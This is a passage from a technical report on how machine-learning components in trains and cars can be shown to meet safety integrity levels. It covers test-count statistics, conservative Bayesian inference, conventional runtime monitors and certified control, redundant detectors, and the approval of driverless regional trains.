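Braband and Schäbe (2020) conclude in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that analysts can set a SIL for an AI system in the same way as for any other control system, because the hazard analysis treats both as black boxes. If braking for an obstacle requires SIL 2, that requirement applies whether a neural network or a laser scanner detects the obstacle.

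People disagree about what evidence would show that a trained model meets its integrity level. A developer could cite the care taken in building the model, as developers of conventional software do, or a low failure rate in tests.

### Does careful development earn a level?

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the levels and adjusting them for AI. Engineers first separate the parts of a function that use AI from the parts that don't. For each AI part, they set the level of rigour for the work based on the SIL, how complex the inputs are and how unpredictable the outputs are. Under this approach, a network that reads one temperature sensor and gives a yes-or-no output should need less rigour than one that plans a path from camera images, even at the same SIL.

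The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much safety a given amount of rigour buys. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show how little a method's track record can prove. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about how often a method produces a product that meets its target. After n successes in n projects, the assessor should expect the next project to succeed with probability

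(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product succeeds is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it falls short. For a new method with no finished products, the estimated chance of success is one half.

Defenders of the levels can reply that conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim about a system after following the practices for its SIL. If missing evidence ruled out process-based levels for machine learning, it would also rule them out for conventional software such as that used in railway signalling.

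But the two cases differ because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, not evidence for any particular failure rate. A program as small as the steering monitor may have a high chance of being fault-free, in which case it would never fail. A detector that missed 20 of the 1,000 people in its test set is certainly not fault-free, so its developers need a failure rate, which rigorous development alone can't establish.

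Integrity levels can still help to organise the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, keeps them and lists questions for judging whether an AI system can achieve the required level, such as whether anyone can explain its output. It acknowledges that current techniques for verifying AI do not give the same assurance as traditional ones. Railways have been more cautious and do not currently use AI for obstacle detection because the task needs a high SIL, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

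### Charging wrong answers to the failure budget

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, would treat a trained model as a statistical model and count its wrong answers against the budget for random failures.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" from a single measurement. Of the 0.1 probability of failure on demand that SIL 1 permits, Braband and Schäbe give half to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

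0.05 = α + 2γ.

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, calculated with pessimistic values for the mean and spread of the measurements. The training sample gives only estimates of the mean and spread, so for each of them γ is the chance that the true value is worse than the pessimistic one. γ counts twice because there are two values. One possible split is α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

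The calculation assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution. With α = 0.025, the threshold between "left" and "right" must lie 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. The same split at SIL 4, where the total budget is 0.0001, gives α = 0.000025 and a threshold 4.06 standard deviations from the mean. A training sample of 1,000 objects would almost certainly contain nothing that far out, so the SIL 4 claim would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution where there are no data. A camera image has millions of measurements and no known distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic, and challenge researchers to build a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when the model that generated the points is unknown.

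Engineers may add the model's failure probability to the hardware's. But installing a second copy of the detector does not justify squaring the model's failure probability, because errors treated as random are not necessarily independent.

### A safety case that states its uncertainty

Burton and Herd emphasize the safety case rather than an integrity level. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), they call for qualitative arguments and measurements that developers keep refining after release. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, take a similar position on end-to-end driving models in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). They consider it difficult to justify such a model from standards alone.

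Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, show how to put a number on the doubt. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. From r correct results and s wrong ones,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

If a detector gets 990 of 1,000 test images right, the result is a belief of 0.988, a disbelief of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.002. These figures assume the test data are fully trustworthy. If the assessor trusts the data only to a degree of 0.9, perhaps because of doubts about the labels, the simplest discounting rule multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.9 and adds the remainder to uncertainty, which rises to 0.102. Testing 100 times as many images of the same kind would lower the uncertainty only to 0.100.

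Somebody has to choose the 0.9, and Burton and Herd acknowledge that such confidence values are themselves uncertain and subjective. Still, an assessor can challenge a written 0.9 more easily than an unstated assumption of 1. The method can also use evidence from service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) counts a breach of a safety indicator as disbelief, not merely as extra uncertainty. However, the method cannot support a claim of one failure in 10,000 while a doubt of 0.1 remains.

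### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a train may fail to stop for at most 1% of obstacles. If its true failure probability is p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a train at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is 299 tests for p = 1%. For a function that works continuously and fails at a rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and the required time is about 3/λ. A rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years.

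If one test fails, the team can still support its claim with a longer series of tests. The figures below are for the upper limit of each SIL band at 95% confidence. The test counts apply to functions that act on demand, and the hours apply to functions that work continuously.

| | Tests, no failure | Tests, one failure | Hours, no failure | Hours, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 46 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁵ |
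| SIL 2 | 299 | 473 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁸ |

Braband and Schäbe quote 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. Their SIL 1 figure is ten times the one in the table because it is for the strict end of the SIL 1 band. Their SIL 4 figure is only for the lenient end of the SIL 4 band.

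The team has to choose its test plan before testing starts. If it plans 299 tests but would extend the run to 473 after seeing one failure, a train whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit has about a 7.6% overall chance of passing, not 5%.

A train that meets the requirement can also fail the 299 tests. One that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the permitted share, has only a 22% chance of passing all of them. To have a 95% chance, a train must miss no more than about 0.017%, nearly 60 times less than the requirement allows. A train that only just meets the requirement will probably fail.

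At the strictest integrity levels, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule of thumb that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for any period without failure has an even chance of failing before it has run for the same period again. A thousand hours without failure are therefore fair evidence that the system will run for another thousand, but almost no evidence that it will run for another million.

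### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually have some opinion about a component's failure rate before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that opinion with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate. Nobody has one, and choosing one for convenience can make the result look better than the evidence warrants.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no worse than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real system could go. The method then searches all the distributions that fit these statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. To reach 95% confidence in a limit p without any failure,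 the number of tests is

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p)).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a self-driving car is no worse. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

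If the train's goal is 0.1% and its limit is 1%, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 83 tests instead of 299, and one with 10% needs 569. An assessor with 95% prior confidence needs none, because that is already the required confidence. The prior therefore needs as much scrutiny as the tests. The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the goal, however long testing continues.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence could rest on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Those subsystems are a reasonable basis for confidence in the whole car, but not in the network.

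A single failure increases the required mileage far more here than in the classical calculation. For a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the 90% assessor would need about 186 million miles with no fatality, and 3.88 billion with one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the type of failure also matters for a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the assessor's evidence leaves open that a good monitor practically never makes one of these errors, a single error of that type suggests that the monitor is not good, and no finite number of later successes restores 95% confidence. If the evidence sets a realistic minimum rate for both errors, confidence can recover, but in one case this takes about 10¹³ further classifications, roughly a thousand times more than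 if the logs had recorded failures without their type.

### Why a sample is weaker than it looks

All these calculations assume independent tests drawn from real operation, but successive video frames tend to contain the same errors. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 299 approaches, 100 frames each and ρ = 0.9, the 29,900 frames are equivalent to about 332 independent frames. The approaches may also be too similar to count as independent, for example if they all use the same dummy on the same sunny afternoon.

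A long failure-free run can eventually reduce confidence in a system. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, the assessor's confidence first rose with the number of successes and then fell towards zero. This happens because an unreliable system can also run for a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, and that explanation becomes more plausible as the run gets very long.

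Test data can also differ from the data a component meets in operation. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) describes a small check of a detector trained on OSDaR23, a German collection of railway images. The researchers gave it pictures of green British signals from 400 metres away, a realistic distance for a driver at 125 mph, and it produced no valid detection. Testing on the German images alone would not have revealed this. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues for testing AI outside the conditions it was trained on. Such tests can expose weaknesses but, like other deliberately hard tests, do not give a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

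A random sample can miss rare conditions. Suppose wet snow sticks to the lens in 0.2% of approaches and the detector then always fails. These failures alone exceed the SIL 3 limit of 0.1%, yet a random sample of 299 approaches has a 55% chance of containing no such case. In a month when the snow affects 5% of approaches, the train fails at least 5% of the time. If the team instead requires a failure probability below 1% in every condition, it needs 299 tests for each, or 516,672 tests for the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example.

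Simulation makes it practical to run that many tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each run succeeded. If an assessor gives the simulator a 90% chance of being realistic enough and treats its results as worthless otherwise, a billion perfect runs cannot raise confidence above 90%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers sufficient testing feasible for some autonomous systems, where testers can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation.

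### What retraining does to the evidence

When a test fails, developers will want to add the failed case to the training data and retrain. The retrained model is a different component that nobody has tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad correction to an ordinary program can reduce its reliability by any amount, and the same holds for retraining. The failed case is also no longer a fair test, because the model has been trained on it.

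Starting again from zero seems wasteful if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence survives. Suppose the old version of the car has driven the 69 million miles it needed:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch. The calculation for the old version started from a 90% prior belief that it met the engineering goal, whereas the calculation for the new version starts only from the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one. Repeating all the earlier tests can strengthen that belief, but justifying 99% confidence in it takes a great many tests.

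Developers also cannot simply extrapolate from steady improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed faults. On that trend, each program would have needed between 19 and 66 years of testing to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even if it handled only one input a minute and tests ran 1,000 times faster than operation.

### Which targets testing can reach

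A limit of 1% per demand is practical to test. If a staged approach to a dummy takes 20 minutes, 299 approaches take about 100 hours, and a team can repeat them after each retraining. At the same pace, a limit of 0.1% takes about 1,000 hours, which is feasible for a final version but not for every update. A limit of 0.01% would take 30,000 approaches, or five years of 40-hour weeks, so the team would have to rely on simulation. These estimates cover one fixed mix of conditions, and setting separate targets for snow, darkness and fog multiplies the testing time.

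For continuous functions, 100 vehicles that each run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure can support the SIL 1 limit. SIL 2 takes 1,000 such vehicles. Testing before release cannot practically support SIL 4 or the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour that ISO 26262 sets for hardware at ASIL D, because either would take about 300 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains running 20 hours a day would need 41 years to accumulate them. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year would need only one year, but customers would already be using the cars, and the maker could not change the model during that year.

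Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit for all systems because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. An operator with a closed site, a slow vehicle and few kinds of obstacle can demonstrate more about safety than a car maker can. For everyone else, Braband and Schäbe see two options: using the AI only where its errors cannot hurt anyone, or having a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL check every dangerous decision.

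## Can a conventional monitor carry the safety requirement instead?

If a team cannot show that a learned component meets a strict integrity level, it can try to design the system so that the component doesn't need one. A conventional monitor then checks the component's output and overrides it when necessary. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain that, under the standards, the monitor takes on the SIL or ASIL that the learned component would have had, and the learned component becomes a QM part.

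### What the monitor must do alone

Suppose a learned planner chooses a car's speed and steering, and one ASIL D requirement is that the car shall not drive into a stationary obstacle in its lane. The decomposition rules let the car maker split this requirement between two independent elements:

- **Monitor, ASIL D(D):** brake in time for any obstacle in the lane, whatever the planner commands.
- **Planner, QM(D):** avoid obstacles in the lane.

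The planner's half has no safety grade, so the safety case can't rely on it. The monitor has to prevent the collision even if the planner accelerates towards the obstacle. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

20 × 0.3 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 39 metres

to stop. The monitor therefore needs a sensor that finds obstacles at 39 metres, or at about 120 metres if the car travels at 130 km/h. It can't share the planner's camera, because low sun could blind both elements together.

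The split limits how much the learned component can contribute. Suppose a train brakes at 1 m/s² and its monitor detects obstacles up to 60 metres away. Ignoring reaction time, the train can travel at no more than about 39 km/h and still stop within that distance. A learned detector with a range of 400 metres would allow about 102 km/h, but the safety case can't rely on the extra range. The detector can still make the journey smoother by slowing the train before the monitor has to apply the emergency brake.

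### Why the monitor may need the perception it is checking

If the requirement concerns a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb, rather than a stationary obstacle, the monitor must be able to recognise pedestrians itself to catch every one the learned detector misses. If a conventional program could do that, the car maker wouldn't need the learned detector. If the monitor uses a second learned detector, the ASIL D requirement again applies to a learned component.

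Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) make a more general version of this argument in *Certified Control*. The researchers, mostly from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents accidents in a wide range of typical conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't have all three properties.

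One example is a monitor that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser light. In snow, some of the light reflects off snowflakes, and a program that filters them out is hard to verify. Without the filter, a monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the points are too close can miss a motorcycle, and one with a much lower threshold will brake for snow on an empty road.

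Existing systems each lack a property that such a monitor needs. The automatic emergency braking in today's cars may act too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of explicit rules for keeping safe distances, relies on the car's full perception system to locate other road users, so the combined system is hard to verify.

### Checking the output against explicit rules

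ISO 26262 already lists range checks, plausibility checks and external monitors as ways to detect software errors. Salay and Czarnecki found that these generally work as well for learned components as for programmed ones. They work best when the danger is apparent from the output itself, as with a steering command that is too large for the car's speed.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls a monitor that keeps the output within set limits a safety cage. It warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the learned component merely imitates the monitor. Fixed limits also work poorly for moving vehicles, because a speed of 50 km/h is fine 100 metres from an obstacle but dangerous at 10 metres. The monitor has to intervene while the vehicle can still reach a safe state.

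Engineers can also write rules for how a detector's output should behave over time. Yang and Wang (2025) tested this with a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA, in *Taming Silent Failures*. The silent failures in the title are confident wrong outputs with no error message. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor that checked this rule used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

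The detector violated the requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, which involved rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. When glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, for example, the monitor detected that someone it had been tracking had disappeared. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

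In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the real pedestrians are known, but a monitor in a car would have to identify them itself. The original rule has a similar gap, because a pedestrian the detector misses can't trigger a violation.

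Yang and Wang also suggest pairing a learned component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor built to ASIL B, for example. Under the decomposition rules, the learned component would then need ASIL B as well.

### Making the learned component prove its answer

In certified control, Jackson and colleagues rely on it being easier to check that an action is safe than to find a safe action, just as it is much easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve one. The main controller, which may contain learned components, must supply a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe, and a small conventional program checks them.

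In their main example, the proposed action is to continue ahead. The controller selects lidar points and leaves out those it believes are snowflakes. The monitor then checks that:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the whole lane;
- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

If the certificate passes, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out the branch's points, the resulting gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate. The sensor would sign each point cryptographically so that the controller can't invent any.

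The researchers tested this on a model car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand.

This design doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, because the certificate shows that the space ahead is empty. However, the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and it may accept a path with a thin pole in it. The lidar must also meet the full safety requirement, since the monitor relies on its readings.

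A certificate is weaker evidence when the question isn't purely physical. The team's lane-marking monitor checked that the proposed lines were parallel, a normal lane's width apart and visible in the camera image. It caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system, but also rejected correct lines when other cars hid them or the paint had faded. An end-to-end network may not produce an intermediate result, such as lane lines, to certify.

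### A vendor's controller for finding free track

The software company CLEARSY has applied the idea to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents the proof of concept. A neural network, trained on 650 images from a train simulation game, finds the track ahead with about 90% accuracy. A conventional controller then uses a second camera to check that two rails 1,435 mm apart are visible along the proposed path and that their curves and slopes are plausible. It uses these checks to calculate how far ahead the track is clear.

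CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the controller. This is the vendor's own account of a demonstration, not of a product in service. The controller may well confirm that the network has found a real track, but an obstacle could still be between the visible rails. If the camera is above the middle of the track, a person half a metre wide standing midway between the rails 100 metres ahead leaves both rails visible up to about 287 metres. Henon's presentation describes no check of the space between the rails. Without one, the controller could report a free distance almost three times the true one.

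### Train signals in the KI-LOK project

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, report more detailed results from the German research project KI-LOK. They studied three shunting signals, one that means stop and two that allow the train to proceed. All three show a pair of half-discs and differ only in their angle. A learned detector finds and labels a signal, and a conventional checker then looks for two similar shapes at the right angle for that label.

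They tested three sizes of detector on 28,283 images, made by pasting 43,638 distorted signals onto pictures from train cabs:

| Detector | False detections, without and with checker | Recall, without and with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 and 2 | 58% and 50% |
| Small | 3,545 and 3 | 61% and 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 and 0 | 52% and 47% |

The checker took only 0.7 milliseconds per signal and removed almost every false detection. It also rejected 10% to 15% of the correct detections and could not recover signals the detector had missed.

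Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, examined what this means for a train. They simulated journeys through a shunting yard, feeding the detector real video images that matched the train's position. Some set-ups also had a safety shield, which used a map of signal positions to ignore signals in impossible places and stop the train if it didn't see a signal where it expected one. Each row comes from 500 runs:

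| Set-up | Distance travelled (simulation units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 6.4 | 100% |
| With checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| With map | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| With checker and map | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The detector alone was perfectly safe, but only because it kept reporting stop signals that weren't there, which halted the train almost immediately. The checker removed every false detection and let the train move, but more than a third of the runs were then dangerous. Using the checker with the map gave worse results than using the map alone.

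Gruteser and colleagues traced this to stop signals that the checker wrongly rejected. If the train had already detected permission to proceed and the signal then changed to stop, the map no longer protected the train, and it could pass the signal. A failed check stops the car in Jackson and colleagues' design, but in KI-LOK a rejected detection had no effect on the train, even when the signal really did show stop.

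Exempting stop signals from the checker raised the safe share with the map to 80.4%, slightly below the share with the map alone. The detector was a research prototype, so these percentages don't predict how a commercial system would perform. But any designer who adds a checker has to decide what the vehicle does after a rejection, and that decision can matter more than the checker's accuracy.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

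A monitor can also use out-of-distribution detection, which rejects input images unlike the training data. SMIRK's anomaly detector did this, and probably rejected a road worker because of his clothes.

A model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs a particular model gets wrong. Such a monitor would have to change whenever the model was retrained, and it would need the right answer for every image.

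Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. Another looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation and similar image properties. The third compared values inside the network with those from earlier correct detections. All figures are shares of the 2,212 test images:

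| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, hardly better than the original 20.2%. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance by itself.

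Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, and consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. On artificially distorted images, the monitor that flags unusual images caught far more errors, but mainly because it rejected nearly every image. In the heaviest fog it rejected about 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%. Rejecting this many images may be acceptable as a signal to stop using the system in fog, but it does not identify which runway the network has missed.

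A team also needs to know how often the monitor works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that engineers can measure its false-alarm rate but not its detection rate for unfamiliar inputs in general, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Simple checks for known causes are easier to count toward the safety requirement. For example, half of all use outside the intended conditions might happen because a car has left Germany. If satellite positioning detects this 99% of the time, the check catches 49.5% of all use outside the intended conditions.

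### Two learned channels

Another option is to install two learned detectors and brake if either finds an obstacle. If each misses 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.01% of them. If they always miss the same obstacles, the combined miss rate stays at 1%.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, express this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. For two detectors that each fail with probability p,

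P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 1.00% |

If two channels each fail with probability p = 0.01, even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between their failures about doubles the joint failure rate compared with independent failures. The relative increase is larger for better detectors, because p² shrinks faster than ρp as p falls. At that correlation, adding a second channel cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of about 100.

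Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had the same training data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had separate data. Changing the network's layout made almost no difference. On the images where the networks were most confident, nearly all their errors coincided, so their agreement did not indicate that they were right.

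Giving each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation further, but not enough to gain the benefit of independent channels. The researchers caution that these small experiments don't directly apply to combinations of cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more physically. A team would still have to measure the correlation, and showing that it is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, so redundancy loses its main advantage.

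If the vehicle brakes whenever either detector reports an obstacle, it also brakes for the false alarms of both. With three detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles, a majority vote would lower the miss rate to about 0.03% if the misses were independent, and it would reduce independent false alarms in the same way. If the detectors make the same errors, voting reduces neither.

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous errors in three or more independent learned components might count as a safe fault, a category that ISO 26262 uses for hardware. They would want the components to have different models, training data and development teams. They also acknowledge that each component may still need the original ASIL's protection against systematic failures, in which case redundancy would not solve the original problem.

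### A simpler fallback, and false alarms on a motorway

When a monitor finds a problem, something has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, carefully verified controller runs beside a more capable one. Engineers calculate the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and that controller takes over before the system leaves those states. Jackson and colleagues cite as an example the Boeing 777, which has a secondary controller based on the flight-control laws of the older 747.

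Simplex protects against bad decisions by the main controller, but the simple controller normally receives the same description of the surroundings. If perception misses a pedestrian, she is absent from both controllers' input. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states formally that a controller that is provably safe with perfect perception loses that guarantee when it uses a learned perception module.

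A shunting train's fallback can usually be to stop, but on a motorway a sudden stop in a live lane can cause a collision. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 18 seconds and 326 metres. During that time the fallback has to keep the vehicle in its lane, avoid other traffic and preferably reach the hard shoulder, so it needs reliable perception of its own.

False alarms can make unnecessary braking frequent. A monitor that makes ten independent checks per second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000 would brake without reason about once every 2.8 hours. Unnecessary hard braking is itself a hazard with its own ASIL, so the monitor has to satisfy separate requirements for missed obstacles and false alarms.

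### Where the route works

A conventional monitor can carry the safety requirement when engineers can describe the danger without using the concept the network had to learn, when an independent sensor can measure it, and when the vehicle has a safe response that is acceptable even if triggered by mistake.

| Function | What a conventional monitor can check | Can it carry the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
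| Limiting steering torque | Motor current, speed and driver's torque | Yes |
| Estimating a battery's charge | Voltage and temperature | Yes, for preventing overcharging |
| Stopping a slow vehicle for anything in its path | Whether the space ahead is empty | Yes, within the sensor's range |
| Passing a shunting signal | Signal's shape, angle and known position | Possibly, if the train stops whenever permission is unconfirmed |
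| Keeping a car in its lane on a motorway | Lane width and visible markings | Only with a fallback that can steer |
| Anticipating a pedestrian's step into the road | Distance and movement, but not intention | No |
| Telling a child from a post box | Size and position | No |

For the last two functions, a car maker can avoid needing the distinction by limiting the car to speeds at which it can stop for anything near the road. If that is too slow to be useful, part of the safety requirement stays with the learned component, and the maker has to justify that component's failure rate directly.

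## How would a driverless train with learned obstacle detection be shown to be safe?

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe and Lille. Barriers keep people and objects off their tracks, so these trains mostly run without obstacle detection. A regional train has to cope with level crossings, trespassers, landslides and fallen trees.

Railway engineers grade automation from GoA0 to GoA4. At GoA2 the train drives itself while a driver watches the track. GoA3 removes the driver, and GoA4 removes all staff from the train. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) say they know of only one certified GoA4 railway that comes close to being a main line. The mining company Rio Tinto owns it, and its trains cross desert and have no obstacle detection.

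Elsewhere, the driver's duty to look ahead has to pass to a machine. Thomas and Conrad list three typical safety goals:

- The train shall recognise potentially dangerous objects in its clearance envelope, the space it needs to pass.
- It shall recognise people in that space, or close enough for the suction of the passing train to endanger them.
- It shall not make unjustified emergency stops.

How accurate the detector must be depends on how the train responds to each detection. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority EPSF, describes a hypothetical train that brakes for a human, animal, tree or rock but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed if it detects smoke, to deal with the risk of fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock is harmless because the train brakes for both, but mistaking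 a rock for smoke makes it speed up towards the rock. For this reason, EPSF will not authorise a learned component by itself, only a complete vehicle or a complete fixed installation.

### Three ways to accept the risk

European law allows three ways to justify a risk: a code of practice, comparison with a similar system, or an explicit estimate. Codes of practice offer little help here. The German project safe.trAIn, which studied a driverless regional train, reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents. According to its final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), there was too little experience with most of these documents to support a recommendation for any particular SIL.

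A similar system must already have an acceptable safety record and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must resemble those of the new system. Driverless metros do not meet these requirements because their tracks are protected, although a supplier may be able to reuse some of their safety objectives.

The remaining option is the explicit estimate. Thomas and Conrad report that in 2023 Braband and others derived levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. In safe.trAIn, safety experts used event trees, which trace how an obstacle on the line may or may not lead to an accident. They found that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so they chose the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as their measure and set its limit at 1%.

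The project equates a 1% probability of failure on demand with SIL 2, though 1% is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. At that rate, the invented fleet of 500 trains from the start of this report, which together meet 250 obstacles a year, would have two or three failures a year.

Meller and colleagues also set the probability of failure on demand (PFD) equal to 1 minus recall. This holds only if recall is measured over a train's whole approach to an obstacle, under realistic conditions, rather than over single images.

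### The driver as the yardstick

A driverless train could be compared with a human driver, who also has a safety record. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the law allows this comparison because it requires functions and interfaces to be similar, not identical. They consider a colour camera similar enough to an eye. They work at a research centre attached to the German railway authority, but their paper is not an official position.

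The comparison requires figures for how well drivers see. Tagiew and Balaji collect results from several countries, including these median distances from German field trials:

| Object | Distance at which drivers detected it |
|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m |
| Car, by day | 300 m |
| Person without a safety jacket, by day | 240 m |
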